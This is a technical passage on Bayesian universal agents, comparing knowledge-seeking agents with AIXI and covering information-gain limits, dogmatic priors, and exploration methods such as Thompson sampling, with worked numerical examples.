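An invented example shows what an agent misses if it considers only the next percept. A room contains the earlier sensor, which reads 1 with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and a locked drawer holding a card marked 0 or 1. The sensor's bias and the card are independent, so there are four possible environments, each with weight 0.25. The agent can read the sensor, unlock the drawer or look in the drawer. Unlocking the drawer always returns the percept 0, and so does looking in it while it is locked. Looking in the unlocked drawer returns the number on the card.

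| Two-step plan | Gain at step 1 | Gain at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sensor twice | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits | 0.742 bits |
| Read the sensor, then unlock | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Unlock, then read the sensor | 0 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Unlock, then look | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first row also lets us check additivity. Two readings agree with probability 0.82, and the agent then gives a weight of 0.988 to one setting of the sensor, a divergence of 0.905 bits from its starting weights. They disagree with probability 0.18, and the weights then return to their starting values, so the divergence is zero. The expected divergence after both readings is 0.82 × 0.905 = 0.742 bits, which equals the sum of the expected gains from the two steps.

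An agent that looks two steps ahead unlocks the drawer, but one that looks only one step ahead reads the sensor forever. Each reading leaves a little doubt about the sensor's bias, so the next reading always has a positive expected gain, while unlocking always has a gain of exactly zero. The agent becomes almost certain about the sensor and never learns anything about the card. If the card were behind ten locks, any horizon of ten steps or fewer would fail in the same way.

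A longer horizon can cause a different problem, procrastination. Suppose the agent always looks three steps ahead and replans at every step. "Read, unlock, look" and "unlock, look, read" both have a value of 1.531 bits. If the agent breaks the tie by reading the sensor first, it faces the same tie at the next step and can put off the drawer forever.

Discounting removes the tie. Sun and colleagues interpret a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ as the agent assuming a 10% chance at each step that it will have to leave the environment. In the example, this agent reads the sensor first, because that plan has a discounted value of 1.341 bits, compared with 1.330 for unlocking the drawer first. After one reading, the plan to read again first is worth 1.021 bits and the plan to unlock first is worth 1.071, so the agent unlocks the drawer. A fixed end date also works, because an agent that keeps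 waiting must eventually unlock the drawer or lose the bit.

### The prior's entropy limits the total gain

Although the agent may live forever, the amount it can expect to learn is limited by how uncertain it was at the start. Let $w_k$ be its weights after $k$ steps and $w_0 = w$ its prior, and assume that the prior has finite entropy. The falls in entropy over $n$ steps telescope, since each intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

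$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[\text{Ent}(w_{k-1}) - \text{Ent}(w_k)\big] = \text{Ent}(w) - \text{Ent}(w_n) \le \text{Ent}(w)$$

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. At each step, the expected KL gain equals the expected fall in entropy, so

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi_\xi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\text{KL}(w_k \,\|\, w_{k-1})\Big] = \text{Ent}(w) - \mathbb{E}^\pi_\xi[\text{Ent}(w_n)] \le \text{Ent}(w)$$

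This holds for every policy $\pi$ and every $n$. An agent with a uniform prior over 8 environments can expect to gain at most 3 bits, however long and cleverly it explores. In the room with the drawer, the limit is 2 bits.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, derive the same limit in a way that gives more detail about individual environments. They study a predictor that does not act, but the argument also applies to an agent that follows any fixed policy. If $\nu$ is the true environment, the mixture gives every percept sequence at least $w(\nu)$ times its true probability. The total expected divergence of $\nu$'s predictions from the mixture's is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w(\nu))$ bits. Averaging this bound over the prior gives $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2(1/w(\nu))$, the prior's entropy.

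The limit is an average under the agent's own beliefs, but the agent acts in only one environment. If the expected gains there add up to more than the prior's entropy, those in other environments must add up to less. Lattimore and colleagues show that in the true environment $\mu$, the expected gains add up to at most $\text{Ent}(w)/w(\mu)$ on average. With a uniform prior over 1,024 environments, this is 10,240 bits, compared with an entropy of 10 bits. For uniform priors they also prove a much lower limit, which grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of environments and comes to about 567 bits here. Some excess over the entropy is unavoidable, since they construct classes of this size in which the total exceeds 33 bits.

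When every environment in the class is deterministic, a stricter limit applies to each individual history. If the mixture gave a percept probability $p$, observing it yields an information gain of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits and multiplies the true environment's weight by $1/p$. That weight starts at $w(\mu)$ and can't exceed 1, so the gains add up to at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ bits. Under the universal prior, this is about $K(\mu)$ bits. The agent can therefore gain only about 20 bits from a deterministic world whose shortest program has 20 bits, whatever actions it takes.

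### Why the universal prior has infinite entropy

For a stochastic class, the argument from entropy needs a prior whose entropy is finite, and the universal prior $2^{-K(\nu)}$ does not qualify. The following derivation shows why. Consider the environments $\nu_2, \nu_3, \nu_4, \dots$, where the only event in $\nu_n$ is that a lamp flashes at step $n$. A program for $\nu_n$ needs some fixed code and the number $n$, which a suitable code can express in about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits. The weight of $\nu_n$ is therefore at least some constant times

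$$\frac{1}{n(\log_2 n)^2}$$

These lower bounds have a finite sum, since the weights themselves add up to at most 1. But an environment with weight $w$ contributes $w\log_2(1/w)$ to the entropy, and $\log_2(1/w)$ is roughly $\log_2 n$ or more here. The contribution of $\nu_n$ is then at least some constant times $1/(n\log_2 n)$, and the sum of those terms grows without bound, though extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, the terms from $n = 2$ to $n = 10^{100}$ add up to only about 6. The infinite entropy thus comes from infinitely many very complex environments, each with a tiny weight.

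A slightly larger exponent repairs the problem. Give each environment a weight proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some small $\varepsilon > 0$. What decides whether the entropy is finite is now the sum of

$$K(\nu)\,2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)} = 2^{-K(\nu)} \cdot K(\nu)\,2^{-\varepsilon K(\nu)}$$

The last factor, $K(\nu)\,2^{-\varepsilon K(\nu)}$, never exceeds $0.54/\varepsilon$, and the terms $2^{-K(\nu)}$ add up to at most 1, so the sum is finite. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is at most 5.4. The bias toward simplicity is now stronger, though every environment still has a positive weight. Before rescaling, the weight of a 100-bit environment is divided by a further $2^{10}$, about a thousand, and that of a 1,000-bit environment by a further $2^{100}$.

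Discounting makes the value of every plan finite without changing the prior. The expected gain of one step cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible percepts, which is 1 bit if there are two. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is then at most 10 bits for any prior. This argument depends on the set of percepts being finite. Sun and colleagues describe an endless row of slot machines in which machine $n$ has $n$ possible outcomes, so its first pull has an expected gain of roughly $\log n$. If new machines become available fast enough, the expected gains grow so quickly that no discount factor below 1 keeps the total finite.

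### What the agents are proved to learn

In the first convergence theorem, published in 2011 (journal version 2014), Orseau proved that the original knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments for a class of horizon functions, which set how far the agent looks ahead at each step. Leike and Hutter, in their paper on computability, state the theorem for both Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA: in the class of all deterministic computable environments, the value of the agent's policy converges to the optimal value with probability 1. "Value" here means the agent's own knowledge-based utility, so the result does not concern reward. Shannon-KSA needs the restriction to deterministic environments because noise distracts it.

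Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter extended the theory to stochastic environments in 2013. They define KL-KSA for any countable class and any prior, but focus on the class of all computable stochastic environments with a prior based on Solomonoff's. They prove in Theorem 7 that KL-KSA's counterfactual predictions also become accurate, so its prior loses influence over them.

The argument is mainly that the agent would follow any policy from which it still expected to gain much information, and that it can't keep collecting information forever. The derivation below assumes geometric discounting with factor $\gamma$, a finite set of percepts and a prior of finite entropy. Let $V^*_t$ be the highest expected discounted information gain of any policy at step $t$.

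Because the agent follows the best policy, $V^*_t$ is also the discounted gain that it expects to collect itself. A gain that it collects at step $k$ counts fully toward $V^*_k$, with weight $\gamma$ toward $V^*_{k-1}$, with weight $\gamma^2$ toward $V^*_{k-2}$, and so on. These weights add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the expected gains add up to at most $\text{Ent}(w)$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} V^*_t\Big] \le \frac{\text{Ent}(w)}{1-\gamma}$$

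For 8 equally likely environments and $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 30 bits. The expected number of steps at which some policy has an expected information gain above 0.1 bits is therefore at most 300.

The inequality bounds the expected sum under the agent's beliefs, $\xi$, but the theorem is about the true environment, $\mu$. Any event is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times as probable under $\mu$ as under $\xi$, so the expected sum in the true environment is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times as large. In the example, this raises the limit to 240 bits and 2,400 steps. Because the terms are nonnegative and the expected sum is finite, the sum is finite with probability 1, so its terms, and therefore $V^*_t$, go to zero.

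$V^*_t$ is a maximum over all policies, including those that the agent declines. If it is small, every alternative promises little information. The expected gain of any policy $\pi$ over the next $m$ steps is at most $V^*_t/\gamma^{m-1}$, and this gain is a weighted sum of divergences in which the true environment has its own term. Since no term is negative,

$$w(\mu \mid h)\,\text{KL}_m(\mu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi \mid h) \le \frac{V^*_t}{\gamma^{m-1}}$$

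The mixture's predictions about $\pi$ must therefore approach the truth, unless the weight of $\mu$ goes to zero. Lattimore and colleagues rule this out with a lemma showing that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true environment never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. With 8 equally likely environments and $\delta = 0.1$, the weight never falls below 1/80, with a probability of at least 90%. In that case, once no policy has an expected information gain above 0.001 bits, the divergence for the next percept is at most 0.08 bits for every possible action.

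The same argument fails for AIXI at the step that covers declined policies. AIXI declines a policy when it expects little reward from it, but that policy may still have high expected information gain. The argument would also fail for the agent that kept postponing the drawer, because that agent always planned to collect a bit of information but never did. Geometric discounting prevents this postponement by making the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

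With discounting and a finite set of percepts, the conclusion holds even when the prior has infinite entropy. We can divide the class into a finite group of environments with nearly all of the weight and an infinite remainder. The finite group can supply only a finite amount of information. The remainder may supply information forever, but its small weight limits how much the agent can expect from it at each step, and discounting keeps the total over future steps small. We can make the remainder's weight as small as we like, so $V^*_t$ must still go to zero.

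The theorem covers what would follow from the history that the agent has actually reached. If the agent has destroyed the drawer, it can correctly predict that there is nothing to see without ever having learned what was written on the card. Predictions at different depths also become accurate at different times. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a bit that the agent can collect only at the fiftieth step of a plan is worth 0.0057 bits now, so the agent may exhaust many nearer sources first.

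The argument also does not show that the agent will learn quickly. Under the universal prior, $1/w(\mu)$ is about $2^{K(\mu)}$, so for an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, the upper limit on the number of informative steps is multiplied by about $10^{30}$. The agent may learn much sooner, but convergence alone does not give a useful limit on how long learning will take.

### How close a computer can come

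No computer can run a universal knowledge-seeking agent exactly. For agents with a finite, computable lifetime and a normalized mixture, Leike and Hutter proved that both Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA have limit-computable $\varepsilon$-optimal policies. This means that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an algorithm that keeps revising its choice of action and eventually settles on one whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The algorithm never indicates when it has settled, so stopping it gives only a provisional answer.

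Exactly optimal policies are harder to compute. The theorem places them in a class called $\Delta^0_3$, which a machine can reach by revising its answers if it also has access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will stop. The difficulty comes from ties. Running more programs for longer gives estimates of each action's value that converge to the truth. If two actions have nearly equal values, the one with the higher estimate may change many times, and if the values are exactly equal, it may keep changing forever. An algorithm that accepts a loss of $\varepsilon$ can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by a clear margin, so it switches only finitely often.

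Leike and Hutter left open whether the $\Delta^0_3$ upper bound can be improved, though they expected that it cannot. AIXI's exactly optimal policies are not limit computable in general, but AIXI also has limit-computable policies that come within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

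## Why complete exploration removes the prior's influence

The convergence theorem for KL-KSA holds for every prior that gives the true environment positive weight. Two designers could therefore choose very different priors and still end up with agents that make the same predictions. An agent that only observes reaches this result without needing to explore, but an agent that acts reaches it only if it explores enough, which a reward maximizer may not do.

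### Evidence overcomes the prior of a passive observer

Suppose two people watch the lamp box while someone else pulls the lever. The lamp lights after 90% of pulls under $\nu_1$ and 30% under $\nu_2$. The first observer starts at 999 to 1 in favor of $\nu_1$ and the second at 999 to 1 against it, so their probabilities that the next pull lights the lamp are 0.899 and 0.301. Suppose $\nu_1$ is true and the lamp lights on 18 of the next 20 pulls. Each flash multiplies the odds of $\nu_1$ by 3 and each dark pull divides them by 7, so the 20 pulls multiply both observers' odds by $3^{18}/7^2$, or about 7.9 million. The second observer now favors $\nu_1$ by about 7,900 to 1, and both observers assign a probability of 0.900 to the lamp lighting on the next pull.

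The first observer's odds are still about a million times the second's, because the evidence multiplied both by the same factor. This difference now barely affects their predictions, since both give $\nu_1$ a weight close to 1.

A bad prior costs a passive predictor only a limited amount. The earlier bound of $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ bits on its total expected error comes to about 10 bits for the second observer. An unlucky history can cost more, but Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total is at most

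$$e\,\ln\frac{6}{\delta}\,\Big(\ln\frac{2}{\delta} + \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\Big)$$

in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. For a prior weight of 0.001, this limits the total to about 306 bits in 99% of cases. If the prior weight were a thousand times smaller, the limit would rise only to about 480 bits.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such predictions also become accurate about the distant future. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use their theorem as a foundation for a theory of agents that model themselves as part of the world. It uses the total variation distance $D$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If $\mu$ has positive prior weight, then with probability 1

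$$D(\xi, \mu \mid h) \to 0$$

as the history $h$ grows. The events may concern the whole infinite future, such as whether the lamp will ever stay dark for 50 pulls in a row. If a second observer has a different prior and therefore a different mixture $\xi'$, the triangle inequality gives

$$D(\xi, \xi' \mid h) \le D(\xi, \mu \mid h) + D(\mu, \xi' \mid h) \to 0$$

The two observers' predictions thus merge with each other because both merge with the truth.

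### An agent that acts chooses its own evidence

For an agent that follows a policy $\pi$, the same theorem gives $D(\xi^\pi, \mu^\pi \mid h) \to 0$, but this result covers only that policy. Two reward maximizers with different priors will often follow different policies, and the theorem does not bound the error in either agent's predictions of what would happen under the other's policy.

Running AIXI for longer does not remove the prior's influence, because AIXI eventually stops exploring. Leike and Hutter trace this to discounting. Because early rewards count for more, the agent has to start exploiting what it knows while it still relies heavily on its prior. It then stops collecting the evidence that could correct that prior.

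### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's Theorem 7 states that for any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and any small number $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to have a value above $\varepsilon$.

The proof constructs an environment that punishes disobedience, which we can call $\nu_{\text{hell}}$. While the agent's actions match $\pi$, this environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. After the first action that departs from $\pi$, it returns the same blank observation and a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic mixture is

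$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_{\text{hell}} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The environment $\nu_{\text{hell}}$ belongs to AIXI's class because $\pi$ is computable and an algorithm can approximate $\xi$ from below. The mixture $\xi'$ also contains $\xi$, so it still gives every environment in the class positive weight. The two coefficients sum to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows.

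While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture give its history the same probability, $\xi(h)$. The posterior weight of the feared environment is therefore

$$w(\nu_{\text{hell}} \mid h) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The history cancels out of the posterior weight of $\nu_{\text{hell}}$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the weight is 0.990 both before the first step and after a billion steps. Bayes' rule is working correctly, because an environment loses weight only when it predicts worse than the mixture, and $\nu_{\text{hell}}$ predicts exactly as well as the mixture as long as the agent obeys.

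Obeying $\pi$ has a value above $\varepsilon$ by assumption. Disobeying earns 0 with probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and at most 1 otherwise, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI would stay with $\pi$ if it earned 0.02 per step, even if another policy would in fact earn 1. It might leave $\pi$ only when it expects 0.01 or less from it.

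Leike and Hutter apply this to simple tasks. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it keep following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. If the agent chooses among slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine with a nonzero expected reward.

There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward learns to predict the bits, because threats about the more distant future don't affect it. If its effective horizon grows without limit, a Bayesian reward maximizer also succeeds in ergodic Markov decision processes, where it can always recover from a mistake. Permanent punishment is impossible in these environments, so a sufficiently patient agent can test everything else without lasting harm.

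Requiring a natural universal machine may not exclude dogmatic priors. One proposal accepts only machines that can simulate an agreed reference machine, and be simulated by it, with short translation programs. The dogmatic machine can meet this requirement if its dogma is simple. It needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. For the reference machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the program's length depends mainly on the complexity of the reference machine and of $\pi$, so a simple dogma such as "always press the same button" adds little. Leike and Hutter also object that the proposal merely moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

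The prior can distort the measurement of intelligence too. Legg–Hutter intelligence is a policy's average value across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some universal prior gives the policy of doing nothing a score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

### A reward maximizer and an information seeker face the same choice

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 0.5 per step and no information. Action $\beta$ is irreversible, and leads to a reward of 0 forever in one possible environment and 1 forever in the other. The agent gives the first environment a prior weight of 0.99.

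The reward maximizer assigns $\beta$ an expected value of 0.01 and $\alpha$ a value of 0.5, so it chooses $\alpha$. In both environments, $\alpha$ yields a reward of 0.5 with certainty, so observing that reward does not change the weights. The agent therefore makes the same choice at every step and never tries $\beta$, and its weight on the bad environment stays at 0.99. If the good environment is the true one, the agent loses half of the achievable reward at every step, even though it perfectly predicts each reward it receives.

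A patient reward maximizer would try $\beta$ once if it could return to $\alpha$ after a reward of 0. With discount factor $\gamma$, the value of this test would be $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5\gamma$, which exceeds 0.5 when $\gamma$ is above about 0.9899. If $\beta$ is irreversible, its expected value is 0.01 for every $\gamma$, so the agent stays with $\alpha$ however patient it is.

An information seeker such as KL-KSA ignores the rewards except as evidence. The first reward after $\beta$ reveals the environment, so the expected information gain equals the entropy of the agent's weights:

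$$0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} + 0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01} = 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

The information seeker would learn nothing from $\alpha$, so it tries $\beta$ at once. A reward of 0 raises the weight of the bad environment from 0.99 to 1, and a reward of 1 lowers it to 0. A more extreme prior would not change the choice. Even if the agent gave the good environment a weight of one in a million, it would still expect to gain 0.00002 bits from $\beta$.

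Now add a second agent of each kind that assigns the bad environment a weight of 0.01, and suppose the good environment is the true one. The optimistic reward maximizer chooses $\beta$ and learns that the environment is good. The pessimistic one keeps choosing $\alpha$, so the two disagree about $\beta$ forever. Both information seekers choose $\beta$ and agree after one step.

### Accurate predictions for every action imply agreement

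By the convergence theorem, in the general case, KL-KSA eventually predicts accurately what would follow from any policy over the next $m$ steps. Two such agents with different priors may have different histories, but by then neither agent's predictions depend noticeably on its prior.

A derivation shows that the predictions would also agree if both agents had the same history. Let $h$ be a history that KL-KSA collected with prior $w$. An onlooker sees the same history but has a prior $w'$, which also gives positive weight to every environment in the class. The onlooker's odds on any environment $\nu$ against the true one are

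$$\frac{w'(\nu \mid h)}{w'(\mu \mid h)} = c_\nu\,\frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\mu \mid h)}, \qquad c_\nu = \frac{w'(\nu)\,w(\mu)}{w'(\mu)\,w(\nu)}$$

The factor $c_\nu$ depends only on the two priors, because the probabilities of the history cancel. KL-KSA's remaining expected gain from a policy $\pi$ is a sum with a term $w(\nu \mid h)\,\text{KL}_m(\nu^\pi \,\|\, \xi^\pi \mid h)$ for each environment $\nu$. When this sum goes to zero, any environment that keeps a substantial weight must predict almost the same percepts as $\xi$, and therefore as $\mu$. If an environment's weight goes to zero under one prior, it also goes to zero under the other, because the odds differ only by the fixed factor $c_\nu$.

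This settles the matter for any finite group of environments. We can choose the group so that it holds nearly all of the onlooker's prior weight. With high probability, the environments outside it never gain enough weight to affect the onlooker's predictions much. Hence, for every policy $\pi$ over the next $m$ steps,

$$D_m(\xi^\pi, \xi'^\pi \mid h) \to 0$$

with probability 1, where $\xi'$ is now the onlooker's mixture and $D_m$ is the total variation distance over $m$ steps. Pinsker's inequality, which turns a KL divergence into a limit on differences in probability, gives a sense of the scale. If each mixture is within 0.001 bits of the truth, each gives any event a probability within 0.019 of the true one. The two agents therefore differ by less than 0.04.

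The onlooker could even be a reward maximizer with a dogmatic prior. Given KL-KSA's history, it would also predict accurately. It fails on its own because of the evidence it chooses to collect, since Bayes' rule would correct its fear if it had the right data. However, the two agents would agree only on predictions, and environments that predict the same percepts keep their prior odds forever.

A short lifetime can prevent even this agreement. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Their universal machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all masks, the probabilities of the first $m$ percepts do not depend on the agent's actions, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any action. Shannon-KSA with the same lifetime would therefore be indifferent too, because its utility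 depends only on those probabilities. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same.

### What if the prior predicts that a test will end all learning?

The hell in Leike and Hutter's proof is as bad for an information seeker as for a reward maximizer, because an agent that receives the same blank percept forever learns nothing more. In the example above, the information seeker had no reason to avoid this risk, since it could learn nothing from $\alpha$ anyway. The case is harder when the agent can still learn something from $\alpha$ and believes that $\beta$ will probably end all learning.

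To derive how long the agent waits, suppose that $\beta$ ends all further learning with probability $q$ and is otherwise harmless, in which case the agent can return to $\alpha$ where it left off. Trying $\beta$ immediately reveals which case is true, with an expected gain of $b$ bits. The $k$th use of $\alpha$ answers a separate question, with an expected gain of $g_k$ bits, and these gains shrink toward zero. Let $G_k = g_k + \gamma G_{k+1}$ be the total discounted gain still available from $\alpha$.

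If the agent tries $\beta$ now, its expected discounted gain is

$$b + (1-q)\gamma G_k$$

If it uses $\alpha$ once more and then tries $\beta$, the expected gain is

$$g_k + \gamma\big[b + (1-q)\gamma G_{k+1}\big]$$

Most of the terms cancel when we subtract the second expression from the first. Trying $\beta$ now is better when

$$g_k < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,b}{1-(1-q)\gamma}$$

Delaying by one step reduces the value of $b$ by a fraction $1-\gamma$. Early on, $\alpha$ is worth more than this loss, so the agent waits. Once $g_k$ falls below the threshold, it stays below, and further delay would only reduce the value of the plan.

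With $q = 0.99$, the expected gain $b$ is again 0.081 bits. The table shows how many times the agent uses $\alpha$ before it tries $\beta$, for two ways the gains from $\alpha$ might shrink.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Threshold for $g_k$ | Uses of $\alpha$ if $g_k = 1/2^k$ | Uses of $\alpha$ if $g_k = 1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00815 bits | 6 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.000816 bits | 10 | 35 |
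| 0.999 | 0.0000816 bits | 13 | 110 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0 bits | no limit | no limit |

The prior delays the test but cannot prevent it, as long as the agent discounts the future and the gains from $\alpha$ go to zero. A more pessimistic prior lengthens the delay. If the agent gives $\beta$ only a one-in-a-million chance of being harmless, with $\gamma = 0.9$ it waits 18 steps in the first case and about 680 in the second.

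The total amount the agent can learn from $\alpha$ sets a more general limit. If that total is 1 bit, the gain from $\alpha$ can exceed the threshold of 0.00815 bits at most 122 times. $\alpha$ can also stand for everything the agent could learn without $\beta$. If that is a million bits and the agent takes the largest gains first, the limit is about 123 million steps. The agent might therefore spend a very long time on safer questions before it tests its fear of $\beta$.

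If the agent were certain that $\beta$ ended learning, $b$ and the threshold would both be zero, so it would never choose $\beta$ while it had anything else to learn. This is consistent with Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's finding that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent that is almost certain delays choosing $\beta$ until it has little left to learn elsewhere.

Without discounting, a delayed gain still counts in full. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the gains from $\alpha$ are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. If the agent tries $\beta$ immediately, it expects a total of 0.091 bits. If it uses $\alpha$ once first, it expects 0.586 bits, and if it uses $\alpha$ ten times first, 1.080 bits. The expected total rises toward 1.081 bits with longer planned delays, but no plan reaches that figure. An agent that replans at every step can therefore always prefer one more use of $\alpha$.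 It then collects nearly 1 bit from $\alpha$ and never gets the 0.081 bits from $\beta$.

As with the locked drawer, a fixed end date stops the postponement. But the undiscounted agent then tries $\beta$ only at its last step, and only if $b$ is larger than the gain from $\alpha$. By then it is too late to use the answer for further learning. An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead, with a minimum of two, never tries $\beta$. Leike and Hutter's definition of knowledge-seeking agents allows both kinds of horizon, because the agent's lifetime may depend on the current step.

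### Adding exploration to a reward maximizer

Reward maximizers lack this drive to test whatever remains uncertain, and later researchers have mostly tried to add it. Leike and Hutter recommended an extra exploration component, similar to a knowledge-seeking agent. Their example was BayesExp, which explores in bursts. Its average value converges to the optimum regardless of which universal machine defines its prior.

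Another method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that its value converges to that of the optimal policy in stochastic environments. In the $\alpha$/$\beta$ example, the dogmatic weight of 0.99 makes tests of $\beta$ rarer but doesn't prevent them, because each draw still has a 1% chance of selecting the environment in which $\beta$ gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent therefore tries $\beta$ after 100 draws on average.

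In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) use a simpler kind of exploration. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action without modeling the environment. It usually chooses the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random on a fixed fraction of steps. They prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and the designer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired. The proof assumes that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true pattern of its future rewards.

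With an exploration rate of 1% and two actions, AIQI would try $\beta$ about once in 200 steps even if it predicted no reward from it. Random exploration works less well when a test takes many steps. Its chance of producing ten particular actions in a row is about $10^{-23}$, whereas an agent that plans for information can carry out the same sequence on purpose.

Randomness also has a theoretical advantage. Kim and Lee cite Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. In 2015, Leike and Hutter still listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. Four years later, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* showed that Inq, an agent that explores at random times, achieves it for bounded horizons.

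Meulemans and colleagues found that the problem can be worse for agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent regards its own actions as evidence about which world it is in. It may believe that departing from its usual policy would show that it lives in a world with low rewards, even if the departure itself did no harm. It then never departs, so it never finds out whether this belief is true. For any environment with several agents and any deterministic policies, Meulemans and colleagues construct beliefs that make each agent's policy its best response and that the agent's observations never contradict.

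They conclude that a Bayesian agent exploring for the sake of later reward often explores too little to overcome dogmatic beliefs. They propose adapting active methods such as Thompson sampling to these self-modeling agents, but leave this to future work. They also warn that active exploration can be unsafe. If $\beta$ really does lead to a reward of 0 forever, an agent that eventually tries it still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could earn more from then on. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, every agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

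## Which parts of the prior survive

An agent that explores everything ends up with predictions that barely depend on its prior. The prior may still affect its weights on environments forever, and may also affect the order in which it asks questions and how long it takes to answer them.

### What converges, and over how many steps

The precise result is about the probabilities of percepts. Take any number of steps $m$, any plan $\alpha$ of that length, and any continuation $h'$ of the history. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* proves for Inq, its exploring reward maximizer, that with probability 1

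$$P^{\alpha}_\mu(h' \mid h) - P^{\alpha}_\xi(h' \mid h) \to 0$$

as the history $h$ grows. KL-KSA's predictions converge in the same sense. The formula contains no posterior weights. The weight of the true environment does stay above some positive number, but that number may be far below 1.

Leike uses the term "weak merging" for accuracy over any fixed number of steps. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem gives strong merging, which covers the infinite future, but only for the policy the agent follows.

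An agent's predictions can converge to the true chance of an event even if its prior gives that exact value probability zero. Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the chance that the next pull will light a lamp from the share of past pulls that lit it. If the true chance is 0.9, the estimate converges to 0.9. But the rule amounts to a uniform prior over all frequencies from 0 to 1, so the probability it gives to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.9 is zero, even after a million pulls.

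Strong merging can also be extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that under a universal prior, confidence in a statement such as "all future rewards will be non-negative" may grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent becomes confident about the near future much sooner. Suppose negative rewards never occur, and at each step the agent assigns a probability to a negative reward exactly $s$ steps later. The expected sum of these probabilities is at most $s\ln(1/w(\mu))$. With $w(\mu) = 2^{-10}$ and $s = 100$, the expected number of steps at which the agent assigns more than a 1% chance to a negative reward 100 steps later is at most about 69,300.

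Predictions can become accurate over every fixed number of steps without becoming accurate over a horizon that keeps growing. If the error in predictions $k$ steps ahead at time $t$ were $k/(k+t)$, for example, it would go to zero for $k = 100$ as $t$ grows, but stay at one half for an agent that always looks $t$ steps ahead. The theorem about Inq's rewards therefore requires a bounded horizon.

### Environments that predict the same percepts

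Evidence changes the odds between two environments only if they assign it different probabilities. Suppose a box has a sealed compartment with a ball in it, and no action ever reveals the ball's color. An agent starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the ball is red. The environment where the ball is red and the one where it isn't assign the same probability to any given history, so the odds are still 3 to 1 after a billion steps. A second agent that started at 1 to 3 will always disagree with the first about the ball's color, even though both make the same predictions about every percept.

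The agent can never reduce its 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the ball. KL-KSA ignores the ball, because no action is expected to yield information about it. A reward maximizer can ignore it too, since rewards are percepts. The surviving odds would matter to an agent whose goal referred to the ball itself, such as one that wanted red balls to exist, and that agent would act on its prior forever.

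The two environments could have differed at first. If a dim glimpse of the ball moved the agent's odds to 12 to 1, and the agent could never see the ball again, the odds would stay there.

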